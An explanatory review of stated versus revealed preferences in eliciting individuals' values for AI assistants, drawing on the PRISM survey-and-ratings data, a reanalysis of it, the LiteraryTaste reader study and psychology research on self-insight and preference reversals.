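# Stated and Revealed Preferences in Eliciting an Individual's Values

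## What are stated and revealed preferences, and what does it mean to elicit a person's values?

A stated preference is what a person says they want or value, whether in a survey, a written description or a reply to a question. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices or ratings. Elicitation is any procedure for getting evidence about a person's preferences or values. AI researchers care about the distinction between stated and revealed preferences because the two often disagree, and an assistant meant to act on one person's values, rather than an average of everyone's, needs evidence about that person.

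Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, give a standard example from economics in which people report that relationships matter more to them than income, but then take the higher-paying job over the more fulfilling one. They argue that choices can also be a poor guide to a person's values. Someone who believes that life is priceless may still forget to fasten a seatbelt. Economists who estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs are studying an unusual group of workers and assuming that these workers can judge small changes in their risk of death, which people do badly.

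The distinction comes from economics. Early economists explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure and that economists would have to use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), and the usual view today is that a preference is a mental state, a judgement that one thing is better than another, and that choices are evidence of it.

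What a person says is also evidence of their values. One can treat an answer to a question as one more piece of behaviour, like buying or clicking, or as a report from the only person with direct access to the mind in question. Much of the argument over whether words or choices should take priority depends on which of these readings one starts from.

AI researchers have come to use "revealed preference" more broadly than economists do. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and Whitefield's team link people's survey answers to their ratings of AI responses. They call the ratings "contextual" preferences because economists use "revealed preference" for a set of assumptions that let one infer preferences from choices. One such assumption is that a person who picks X when Y is available will not elsewhere pick Y when X is available. Sensible people can violate this assumption, as in an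 example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A guest stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about the evening from the new option. A rating of an AI response can similarly depend on the prompt and the other responses shown beside it, so "contextual" is the more careful word. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyses the same ratings but calls them revealed preferences, in the wide sense that covers anything an observer infers from choices or ratings.

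### Preferences and values

A preference is a ranking of particular things, such as one response over another, while a value is a standard that a person applies across cases. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), values reach beyond specific actions and situations, and people use them as criteria. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter at work, in politics, with family and with strangers.

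Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values more narrowly, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you are picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend. You want a place that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Both criteria guide your choice, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something you care about for its own sake.

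The example also shows why an AI system that must act in new cases needs more than a list of preferences. Knowing that you preferred one restaurant to another doesn't help it choose in a city that has neither, but the criterion behind that preference still applies. Preferences also depend on what the person currently understands about the options, as Klingefjord and colleagues point out, so they can change when the person learns something even if the underlying value stays the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument: people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a model that treats preferences as basic leaves out what produced them.

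Current practice mostly works from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training assistants, people compare or rank responses, and developers use those judgments to fit a model that scores new responses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as a substitution of preferences for values. The substitution is less crude than it sounds, because the model in effect infers a standard from the examples and applies it to responses that nobody has rated. But that standard may be one the person would never recognise, such as "longer is better", and the developer can't tell from the comparisons whether the person cares about length or about something that long answers tend to contain.

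### Three ways of eliciting

In self-description, people state their standard directly. In PRISM's survey, participants moved a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software recorded a score from 0 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on it. Other items covered attributes such as safety, creativity and helpfulness. Participants also wrote two short texts, one on how an AI should always behave (which Kirk and colleagues call a "constitution") and one on their own values and guiding principles. A known weakness of sliders is that people rate almost everything as important. Average scores in PRISM were about 89 for factuality and 90 for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues therefore use relative scores, subtracting each person's own average and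 dividing by the spread of that person's answers, so that a stated priority means "more important to me than the other things on the list".

In ratings and pairwise choices, people judge something concrete. PRISM's participants typed an opening prompt, received up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ratings show how strongly a person prefers one response to another, and an analyst can turn them into a ranking but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider is more demanding to use and adds noise. A pairwise choice is simpler. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans two completed life stories at a time, with income and age at death varied at random, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They could estimate from thousands of such choices how much income people would give up for a longer life,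 although no respondent had named a figure.

Researchers distinguish stated from revealed preferences in different ways. Many economists would call these choices between hypothetical lives stated preferences, because nobody received the life they picked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also use that term for direct comparisons between options. Research on AI personalisation tends instead to distinguish between describing what one wants and judging a particular thing.

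Clarifying questions in conversation mix the two. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview people about a specific request to an AI, such as one from a parent whose children misbehave, and draw out what each person thought a good reply should attend to. The results were more specific than a word like "freedom". For example, one criterion from the interviews about abortion advice was whether the reply could help find actions that affirm the person's autonomy. Answers in these interviews are still stated preferences, but they concern a particular case. The interviewer can also base each question on the answers so far, which makes the elicitation active. Some systems calculate which question to ask, for example by using expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty from a question's answer.

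Tomasz, a hypothetical person, runs a bakery. He sets the sliders to 95 for factuality, 92 for helpfulness and 60 for safety. In the text box, he writes that answers should be short because he has no time for essays, and that he doesn't need a machine telling him to see a doctor. A week later, he asks whether his mother can take a common painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. He gives a two-sentence response 51 and a three-paragraph response 84. The longer response explains how the drugs interact, lists the signs to watch for and suggests calling the pharmacist. When the assistant later asks whether he also wants short answers about his family's health, he says he wants them for the shop but wants full detail when the question is about his mother.

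All three answers are sincere. An assistant that followed what he wrote in the text box would have told him too little about the tablets, and one that followed his rating would start sending him three paragraphs on flour prices. His reply in the conversation reconciles the two, but we have only his word for it, and he gave it after someone else had suggested the distinction. His reply also doesn't explain why the response he liked best was one that sent him to a professional.

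### A simple model of choice

To compare these sources of evidence, researchers need a common form for them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that most values are relative, in that they help a person pick the better of several acceptable options, and that they frequently conflict, so that anyone adding up scores on several criteria has to decide how much weight each one gets. The simplest model does exactly this. Write φ(x) for the features of a response x, properties measured from its text such as its word count, and w for the weights one person puts on them. The utility of the response is

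u(x) = w·φ(x)

which means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The Bradley–Terry rule then gives the probability that the person picks response a over response b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

When two options have equal utility, the probability of choosing either is 0.5. The probability of choosing the better option rises to 0.73 when the utilities differ by 1, and to 0.95 when they differ by 3. This rule is the two-option case of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in utility.

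Take two features, length and the amount of cautionary language, each in standard deviations from the average response. Tomasz's long response a scores 1.5 on length and 0.5 on caution; the short response b scores −0.5 and 0. Suppose that his ratings over many health questions yield a weight of 0.8 on length and −0.5 on caution. Then

- u(a) = 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.95
- u(b) = 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.5 × 0 = −0.40

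The difference in utility is 1.35, so the model's probability that he picks the long response is 0.79. If we instead take the weights from what he wrote, length gets −0.6, because he asked for short answers, and caution stays at −0.5. The utilities become −1.15 for the long response and 0.30 for the other, and the probability that he picks the long response falls to 0.19. This drop comes entirely from changing the source of the weights.

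The model can represent his reply in the conversation as a third feature, which equals length if the question concerns his family's health and 0 if it doesn't. If the weights are −0.6 on length and 1.4 on the new feature, the effective weight on length is 0.8 for a question about his mother's tablets and −0.6 for one about flour. Features like this let the model account for context, but each one adds a weight to learn.

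The model's predictions depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same amount to every response's utility doesn't change them. Doubling all the weights keeps the ranking the same but raises a choice probability of 0.79 to 0.94. Large weights can therefore reflect either strong preferences or merely consistent answering, and choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues fit the same kind of weighted sum directly to ratings, comparing only responses to the same prompt. In their model, a feature's weight is the number of rating points a response gains when that feature rises by one standard deviation.

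Because the model adds up weighted features, it also assumes that the worth of one feature doesn't depend on the level of another, unless their combination is included. Giving every option a number assumes that the person can compare any two options and that their preferences don't form a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. No pair of numbers represents her position, because even equal numbers would wrongly imply that she is indifferent.

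### What counts as success

People who say that an elicitation method "works" may mean any of three things.

Saying that a method elicits a person's values may mean that it predicts the person's next choice. To test this, researchers leave some choices out when fitting the model, then count how many of those pairs of responses it ranks correctly. A model can do well on this test without any information about the individual. A pooled model, fitted to everyone's data together, will often predict one person's choices correctly because most people prefer a coherent answer to a garbled one. A fair test of personal information therefore measures how much that information improves the pooled model's predictions.

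They may mean that it describes the person correctly, with the right weights on the right things. This is harder to check, because nobody can look up the true weights. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations and checked whether the two sets agreed. Psychologists have long studied a related quantity, self-insight, which is how closely the weights people report match the weights recovered from their judgements. Robert Nozick raised a doubt that applies to both methods. He held that people assign weights to reasons in the course of deciding. If he was right, then for some questions there is no correct description until the person has made up their mind.

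Or they may mean that the person endorses the result. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed 500 Americans, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. This was reasonable to measure, because they wanted values that the people affected would recognise and endorse. But it isn't evidence that the interviews would predict what those people choose. Tomasz would happily endorse a profile in which he likes short answers, yet that profile gives a probability of only 0.19 to the response he preferred on the question about his mother's tablets. A profile in which he likes long answers would have predicted that choice well, but he would have rejected it.

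## How well do survey answers predict how people rate AI responses?

Tomasz is invented, but researchers can look for the same mismatch in real people. They need data in which each person says what matters to them and then judges actual responses, and few datasets include both. PRISM was, as far as its creators know, the first to link detailed survey answers to ratings. In PRISM, the answers predict the ratings weakly, though how weakly depends a great deal on how researchers measure the qualities people say they care about.

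### What PRISM recorded

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in one month at the end of 2023. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Roughly half of the participants came from two samples that Prolific matched to the UK and US populations by age, ethnicity and gender. Most of the others came from 33 country-specific studies.

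Everyone first took the survey, which included the importance sliders and the written "constitution". They saw responses only afterwards, so their survey answers can't have been a reaction to the responses they later rated. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to the conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. The software sent each opening prompt to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21 that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open models. Participants rated each response on a slider that produced a score from 1 to 100, without seeing the score or knowing which model had written the response. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations.

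After each conversation, participants scored the response they had rated highest in the opening turn on seven of the survey's attributes, such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then scored how much each attribute had mattered in their choice. They had also rated each attribute's general importance in the survey, so there are three scores per person for each attribute.

Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's performance scores and reasons over all their conversations and found that the averages correlated weakly with the survey answers. But performance scores and reasons correlated strongly with each other for every attribute except safety. For example, people who saw creativity in a response tended to say they had chosen it for its creativity, whether or not they had said in the survey that creativity mattered.

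Several things could produce this mismatch without anyone being wrong about their own values, and Kirk and colleagues name most of them. People may struggle to say what they want without a particular case in front of them, or may say they care about safety because they think a researcher expects it. They may care about safety but find none of the four responses safe. Their conversations may never involve anything dangerous, so safety doesn't affect their ratings. The task itself may also affect their behavior, since someone who cares about safety might still enjoy provoking an "anti-woke" model for a few minutes when there are no consequences.

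Participants could mark an attribute as not applicable. When asked whether they had chosen a response because it reflected their values, they marked it not applicable 21% of the time in conversations with no set topic and 7% of the time in conversations about controversial subjects. An average over a person's reasons therefore depends partly on what that person talked about.

The scores also vary too little to show much of a correlation. People rated almost everything in the survey as important, and the scores they gave their chosen responses clustered near the top of the scale. When nearly everyone gives nearly the same answer, much of the remaining variation comes from small accidents in where people place the slider.

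A more basic limitation is that these correlations compare survey answers with the reasons people gave for their choices, and both are self-reports. Even if the two disagree, it is still an open question whether the survey answers predict the ratings themselves.

### Testing stated priorities against the ratings

Chen and colleagues take up that question in a working paper of October 2026. They use PRISM's opening turns, where each person rated different models on the same prompt. After they removed responses of one or two words, this left 29,347 responses from 1,396 participants. In their model, a person's weight on an attribute can depend on what that person said in the survey:

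rating = c + Σ_k (β_k + γ_k S_ik) x_k + m + p + error

The term x_k is how much of attribute k a response has compared with the other responses in the same conversation, in standard deviations. S_ik is person i's stated priority for attribute k relative to their other answers. The remaining terms are constants for the conversation (c), the AI model that wrote the response (m) and the response's position on the screen (p). Each conversation has its own constant, so it makes no difference that some people rate everything generously or that some prompts are easy to answer well.

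The weight on an attribute is the whole expression in brackets. β_k is the weight for a person who rates the attribute at their own average importance. γ_k is how much the weight rises when a person's stated priority is one standard deviation higher. γ_k should be positive if people reward what they say they care about, and zero if what they say has no bearing on what they reward.

Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness by how similar a response was in meaning to the prompt. For the average participant, an increase of one standard deviation in this similarity went with about 3.7 more rating points, and γ was 0.69. Someone who put helpfulness one standard deviation above their other priorities would therefore give such a response about 4.4 extra points, compared with about 3.0 for someone who put it one standard deviation below. Among the seven attributes, this was the clearest sign that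 survey answers agreed with ratings, but it was not statistically significant after a correction for testing seven attributes, unless Chen and colleagues used raw importance scores instead of relative ones.

### Three measures of the same attribute

A survey item names a quality like "safe", which a computer then has to detect in a text. Chen and colleagues began with one simple measurement per attribute, which they call a text proxy. For safety, they counted cautionary phrases, such as advice to consult a professional. For factual and informative content, they counted numbers and capitalised words per hundred words, ignoring capitals that begin a sentence. For the presentation of several viewpoints, they counted phrases like "on the other hand". For good writing, they looked for defects such as text that breaks off or repeats itself.

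With these proxies, the average γ over the seven attributes was 0.08, not distinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues had also planned a slightly simpler analysis before estimating any results, and it gave 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Even the top of that interval is only a quarter of a rating point. The average ranged from −0.04 to 0.14 when they changed the sample, the scaling of the ratings or some of the proxies. They also shuffled the survey answers among participants 1,000 times, so that the model used another participant's priorities instead of the person's own. The correct pairing did not reliably give a larger γ than the shuffled ones (p = 0.17).

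People may not know what they want, but it is also possible that the proxies miss what they mean. Chen and colleagues tested the second possibility by comparing the proxies with the performance scores. People tended to rate responses with fewer defects as better written and those with more viewpoint phrases as covering more viewpoints, although both associations were small. The count of cautionary phrases had almost no relation to how safe people found a response, and the count of numbers and names had almost none to how factual they found it. A participant could therefore care a great deal about safety, consistently favor responses they found safer, and still show a γ of zero on the count of cautionary phrases.

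So they built two further measures of the same seven attributes. For the first, they took twelve features of the text, including length and formatting, and found the combination that best predicted the performance scores people gave on each attribute. The safety composite, for example, is the combination that best predicted how safe people rated a response. They fitted these composites on a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half.

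The other measure ignores the response's text and uses other people's opinions of the model that wrote it. If participants in one half of the sample tended to find a model's responses safe, Chen and colleagues counted every response from that model as safe when they analysed the other half. Participants never saw these opinions. People who care about safety may also be quicker to see it, so Chen and colleagues removed from each rater's perceptions the part that the rater's own survey answers could predict.

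| How the attribute is measured | What differs in the measure | Mean γ, estimated separately | Mean γ, all three in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | each response | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Composite fitted to perceptions | each response | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | each AI model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

With the same survey answers and ratings, the average γ ranges from almost zero to nearly one point, depending on the measure. The difference between the text proxies and other people's perceptions was statistically significant (p = 0.002 after correction). The composites fall in between, and Chen and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish them from either. They planned the text-proxy test in advance, with other people's perceptions as a secondary check, but added the comparison among all three measures later, so that comparison needs to be repeated on new data.

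### How much is 0.93?

Suppose Tomasz had set only three sliders, at 95 for factuality, 92 for helpfulness and 60 for safety. Safety would then be about 1.4 standard deviations below his own average. With a γ of 0.93, a response from a model that others find one standard deviation safer would gain 1.3 fewer points from him than from someone who gives safety average priority. By comparison, he rated his two responses about the blood-pressure tablets 33 points apart, and the typical gap between the best and worst response in a PRISM conversation was 52 points.

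For a whole profile of seven attributes, the effect is smaller than the sum of seven such adjustments. People tended to see the same models as good at everything, and the perceived attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. A person's relative priorities sum to zero because they are measured from that person's own average. So when a model is strong on all seven attributes, the points it loses on those the person cares less about largely cancel the points it gains on the others. If γ is 0.93 for every attribute and the correlation between any two is 0.92, the typical adjustment to a response's predicted rating is roughly 0.7 points. The estimated γs differ between attributes, so the adjustment could be somewhat larger, but still only a point or two. A relation can therefore be statistically secure and still have very little effect on which response is rated highest.

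In the model with all three measures, γ for other people's perceptions was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for good writing, but only 0.17 for whether a response reflects "my values", although each estimate is uncertain. The low figure makes sense because people largely agree on what good writing looks like, but each participant judged "my values" against their own. Other people's opinions may therefore be the wrong measure for the attribute closest to the subject of personal values.

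### Is it about the particular attribute?

If people see the same models as good at everything, the seven perceived attributes might all be measuring general quality under different names. Then it shouldn't matter which attribute is paired with which survey answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by mismatching them, for instance by pairing the priority a person gave to safety with other people's perceptions of a different attribute. They did this in six ways that covered every possible mismatch, and the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06.

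Part of that drop is expected because the scores are relative. A person who puts safety high has to put something else low, so if the correct pairing gives a positive γ, the mismatched ones will tend to come out around zero or slightly below. The largest result among the six mismatches, 0.28, is more informative, and it is still far below 0.93. Chen and colleagues also subtracted each model's average over all seven attributes, to leave only what people thought the model was unusually good or bad at. The average γ was then 0.29, smaller but clearly above zero. People who say they care about an attribute seem to give somewhat higher ratings to models that others find strong on that attribute in particular.

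It is less clear why this measure gives a larger γ than the others. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that the reason is that survey answers and perceptions are both about qualities like safety, whereas a count of phrases is about something else. But other people's perceptions are also averaged over many raters, which reduces noise, and noise in a measure pulls its γ towards zero whatever the measure is about. If the true value were 0.93, a measure with a correlation of only 0.1 with the real attribute would yield a γ of about 0.09, close to what the text proxies gave. The composites correlated at between 0.01 and 0.12 with the perceptions of people outside the half used to fit them. Other people's perceptions of a model were much more repeatable. When raters were randomly split in half, the two halves' perceptions correlated at 0.35 for safety and up to 0.83 for good writing.

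Chen and colleagues acknowledge this objection, along with a second one about selection. Participants described only the response they had liked best, so a model's average for safety comes only from the times it won. A model that is usually reckless but sometimes excellent would therefore look safer than it is. To settle the matter, researchers could have independent judges score every response on every attribute, without knowing who preferred it, and then compare measures that are equally reliable. Until someone does that, the low γ for the text proxies is weak evidence that people lack self-insight, because people who know exactly what they reward would have produced much the same figure.

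Chen and colleagues did not find that participants who were very familiar with language models described their preferences more accurately than other participants. But they made this comparison using the text proxies, where there was hardly any agreement to begin with.

### Readers choosing between short texts

Even on a controversial question, one response can be better than another in ways that most people would recognise, such as being clearly written. Preferences between literary passages are more purely a matter of taste, so a person's own account of their taste might be more useful. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 readers $100 each. The readers filled in a survey on how much they read, why they read, which genres they enjoy and how important they find twelve qualities such as "original style" or "rich characters". Each reader then picked the passage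 they preferred in each of 100 pairs, with passages about 150 words long. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poetry and online writing forums, and in 600 of the 2,000 pairs a language model had written one of the two.

Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only a little more often than they would by chance. Their agreement averaged 0.14 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. With this much disagreement, personal information could help a lot in predicting each reader's ratings.

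Chung and colleagues then tried to predict each reader's choices. Given a reader's survey answers and demographic details, OpenAI's o4-mini picked the passage the reader had chosen in 61.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A small language model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's own choices and tested on the other ten was about 76% accurate. Models that were trained on many readers' choices and given the survey answers did worse than models trained on one reader alone. With the same fine-tuning method, their accuracy was 54%. The researchers conclude that stated preferences contain some relevant information but are of limited use.

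The 61.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how well o4-mini would predict a reader's choices if it knew nothing about that reader. Chung and colleagues don't report this for individual readers, but they did ask o4-mini which passage people in general would prefer, and its answer matched the majority of the three readers in roughly 68% of pairs. When agreement among readers is as low as 0.14, a typical reader sides with the majority about 79% of the time. If o4-mini's mistakes are spread evenly, it would match any one reader in about 60% of pairs. The survey answers may therefore have added about one percentage point, or nothing.

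The same doubt applies to the paper's best result using survey answers, 63.4% on readers whose choices the system had never seen. That system starts from weights shared by all readers and uses the survey only to adjust them slightly. The paper gives no figure for the shared weights alone.

The 76% is probably too high. In each round of fine-tuning, Chung and colleagues ran the model through the training choices ten times, tested it after every pass, and kept the pass with the best accuracy on the test pairs. Each test had at most ten pairs, so luck plays a large part. Random guessing on ten pairs would average about 74% if only the best of ten independent attempts were reported. Successive passes through the same data give similar results, so the real inflation must be smaller than that, but one can't tell from the published figures how much of the 76% would remain under a stricter test.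 The 54% involves the same kind of selection, but on much larger test sets, where luck has less influence, so the gap between the two figures looks wider than it is.

Some of the paper's methods don't involve this selection. A simple statistical model trained on a reader's own 90 choices was right about 62% of the time. o4-mini was right 61.4% of the time when given a profile of the reader that another language model had written from those choices, and adding the survey answers to the profile didn't change its accuracy. On these more comparable figures, 90 choices predicted a reader's taste about as well as a survey did, and neither did much better than general taste alone would.

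Chung and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the weak results with survey answers. Their questions may not have covered what drives a choice between two passages, 60 readers may be too few to learn how answers relate to choices, and the answers may be unhelpful or even contradict the choices. The survey's questions support the first explanation. Readers were asked how important a gripping or surprising plot is, but a 150-word passage has hardly any plot. They were also asked how often they exercise or play video games.

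When a survey question did correspond to something in the passages, readers' answers sometimes matched their choices. Chung and colleagues grouped readers by the kinds of writing they chose. In one group of nine, whose choices leaned towards suspense, all nine had said in the survey that they enjoy crime, mystery or thrillers. This is only an illustration, because the researchers looked for answers that fitted each group after forming it. But we would expect this pattern if survey answers predict choices poorly partly because of the questions asked.

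### What "poorly predict" means here

γ measures differences between people, and this limits what a γ near zero can mean. Nearly all of PRISM's participants said that factual answers are important. If they all also reward factual answers to the same degree, the survey has described every one of them correctly, and yet γ is zero, because the small differences in where people left the slider don't correspond to anything. The finding is that knowing how one person's answers differ from another's tells you little about how their ratings will differ. A developer who wants to know whether people in general care about factual answers has no reason here to distrust a survey. One who plans to adapt an assistant to each user on the strength of seven sliders does have a reason, especially as Chen and colleagues found that adding the sliders to a pooled model brought no detectable improvement in predicting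 held-out choices.

The finding also comes from a particular kind of question. Participants used sliders to rate the importance of broad qualities, without seeing an example, and could rate everything as important. The same participants' other statements were more informative. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments did give length less weight in their ratings, and the reasons people gave for choosing a response matched the qualities they said they saw in it.

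PRISM's responses also differ from those of current assistants. Its 21 models date from 2023, and some were weak even then. Nearly 13% of the responses that Chen and colleagues analysed stop mid-sentence, and a few continue with an invented user message. When one of four responses is broken, people agree on what is wrong with it, and their individual priorities hardly affect their ratings. With four competent responses, personal taste might decide more of the choices, or the responses might be so alike that people rate them almost at random. PRISM's data cannot settle which of these would happen.

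Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep to about 50 words, partly so that length would not dominate the ratings, and the typical response had 57. Responses this short have little room to be creative, set out several viewpoints or explain a risk properly. Tomasz's three paragraphs on drug interactions, for example, would not have fitted. Someone who cares about any of these qualities may therefore have had few chances to reward it.

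The participants were crowdworkers who had to think of something to ask. They didn't have to act on the answer and had little reason to check whether it was true. People rated factuality among the most important qualities, but a reader can rarely judge it from a short text without looking things up. Under these conditions, a person who sincerely values factual answers can only reward the ones that sound factual. Someone asking a real question about their sick mother might put more effort into finding out whether the answer is true. LiteraryTaste avoids this difficulty because readers don't need to check any facts to know whether they like a passage, but it has only 60 readers and the measurement problems described above.

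Finally, participants stated their priorities only once, before they used the models. Some of the gap between their stated priorities and their ratings could be ordinary inconsistency, which would also appear if the same person took the survey twice. Estimating how much requires surveying each person more than once. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may provide the data, since it brought back 530 of the original participants after two years and again recorded what they said they wanted from an AI.

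## Why do people's descriptions of what they want miss what they choose?

Suppose someone says in a survey that safety matters a great deal to them, but their ratings don't reflect it. They may not know what drives their ratings, in which case a developer should trust the ratings and stop asking. The question may have been about the wrong thing, in which case a better question would help. Or they may have had no settled preference to describe. These explanations can all be partly true, and some of the evidence for them comes from psychology experiments unrelated to AI.

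### People may not know what moves them

Nisbett and Wilson gave the best-known version of the pessimistic answer in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing the actual cause. These explanations should therefore be accurate only when the real cause is easy to notice and is the kind of thing people expect to matter.

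In some experiments, people's behaviour changed but their descriptions of themselves didn't. In one, participants took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. The experimenter told some of them that the research was important and gave others little reason beyond his own curiosity. The second group reacted less to the new shocks and learned faster, apparently because they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful. In another experiment, people with a phobia of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own steady heartbeat. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were just noise, but they reported no less fear.

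Nisbett and Wilson asked the researchers who had run studies of this kind how closely reports and behaviour had correlated. Only three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero.

Three replies are not many, and experimenters build such studies around influences that participants are unlikely to suspect, so by Nisbett and Wilson's own account, reports should be least accurate in these cases. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review selective and argues that their data don't hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the hints that let participants guess what a researcher expects of them. Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report.

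Research on self-insight is closer to the case of AI ratings. A researcher might ask someone to score fifty job candidates who differ in grades, experience and test scores. A regression on those scores recovers the weight the person gave to each fact. The person also divides 100 points among the facts by importance, and the researcher compares the two sets of weights. Slovic and Lichtenstein discussed such studies in 1971, Reilly and Doherty returned to the question in 1992, and Karelaia and Hogarth published a meta-analysis of related studies in 2008. Chen and colleagues interpret this literature as showing that people have partial self-insight, and that the amount depends on how one measures it.

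Suppose Tomasz, the hypothetical baker, gives 80 points to detail and 20 to length. If the long responses he sees are nearly always the detailed ones, the reversed weights will predict his ratings almost as well, and which pair the regression returns will depend largely on chance. He could therefore appear to know his own preferences very well in one sample of responses and very poorly in another.

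To show that people lack self-insight, a researcher would need to find that their reports still fail when qualities are measured as the person perceives them, and that the recovered weights are reliable enough to judge those reports against. The PRISM data meet neither condition. Survey answers matched ratings better when Chen and colleagues measured qualities through other people's perceptions. With a median of six conversations per person, the weights from one half of someone's conversations also hardly agreed with those from the other half.

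That leaves limited self-insight unproven, but PRISM doesn't rule it out. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature. A response one standard deviation longer than the others got about 5.6 more points, but the survey had no question about length. Length is easy to notice, but people may not think of it as a good reason to prefer an answer, which is when Nisbett and Wilson would expect their reports to be wrong. We don't know whether participants would have said that length mattered to them if asked.

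### Qualities and the cues people read them from

A person who knows exactly what they want can also appear not to if the analyst measures something else. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond described the structure of this problem in 1955, in what is now called the lens model of judgement.

Someone who wants a factual answer can't see factuality directly, so they judge it from cues such as the answer's length, the figures in it or its confident tone. Each cue has some connection with factuality, though it may be weak. The reader combines the cues into an impression of how factual the answer is, relying on some more than others, and that impression affects the rating. When a reader relies on a poor cue, their mistake is about the answer rather than about what they want.

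Suppose, in an invented example, that Tomasz truthfully says factuality matters most to him in an answer. His impression of factuality rises by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in length, and by 0.1 for each standard deviation increase in the number of figures and names. Each standard deviation of that impression adds 10 points to his rating. A regression of his ratings on these two features will therefore give a weight of 6 to length (10 × 0.6) and 1 to figures and names (10 × 0.1). An analyst who uses figures and names to measure factuality would probably conclude, wrongly, that Tomasz likes long answers and hardly cares about facts.

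In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found signs of this pattern when they compared text features with the scores people gave their chosen responses. People tended to rate responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints when they were longer than the alternatives. They also tended to rate responses with lists and headings as more helpful, and refusals as less helpful. For five of the seven qualities, the feature most closely associated with people's ratings was one the survey never mentioned.

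All of these associations are small. An extra standard deviation of length relative to the competing responses was associated with only 0.09 standard deviations more perceived factuality, or 0.16 when Chen and colleagues used the response's own length instead. Length may also be a good cue, since a longer answer has room for more facts, and these data can't show whether people's impressions were right.

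In the 1970s, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts behaviour best when both are equally specific about the action, its object, the setting and the time. Someone's general concern for the environment may predict how they behave over a year and across many situations, but predict little about whether they will take the bus next Tuesday. PRISM's sliders are similarly general. The statement "It is important that an AI language model produces responses that are safe" specifies no topic or occasion, whereas a rating concerns one response to one prompt.

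On this view, general statements should match general measures of behaviour, and specific statements should match specific ones. The better match between survey answers and other people's perceptions is consistent with this, but those perceptions were also a more reliable measure, which could produce the same result. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask people about the same dimension in both abstract and concrete terms, then have them rate responses that vary along it. If the abstract answers predicted the ratings as well as the concrete ones did, the difference in abstraction would not explain the mismatch between what people say and what they choose.

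### Preferences that form while someone is asking

So far we have assumed that the person gives each quality a definite weight, which they or the analyst might get wrong. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects what they construct.

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated with gambles in the early 1970s. Suppose bet A pays €10 with a probability of 0.9 and bet B pays €90 with a probability of 0.1, so both are worth €9 on average. When people choose between bets like these, many choose A. When they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for B.

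Suppose someone chooses A over B, but asks €8 for A and €12 for B. By their prices, they would rather have B than €10, and would rather have €10 than A. Together with the choice this gives

u(A) > u(B) > u(€10) > u(A)

which no set of numbers can satisfy. If the person acted on all of these judgements, a trader could sell them B for €12, let them swap it for A, which they prefer, and buy A back for €8. They would end up with no bet and €4 less than they started with.

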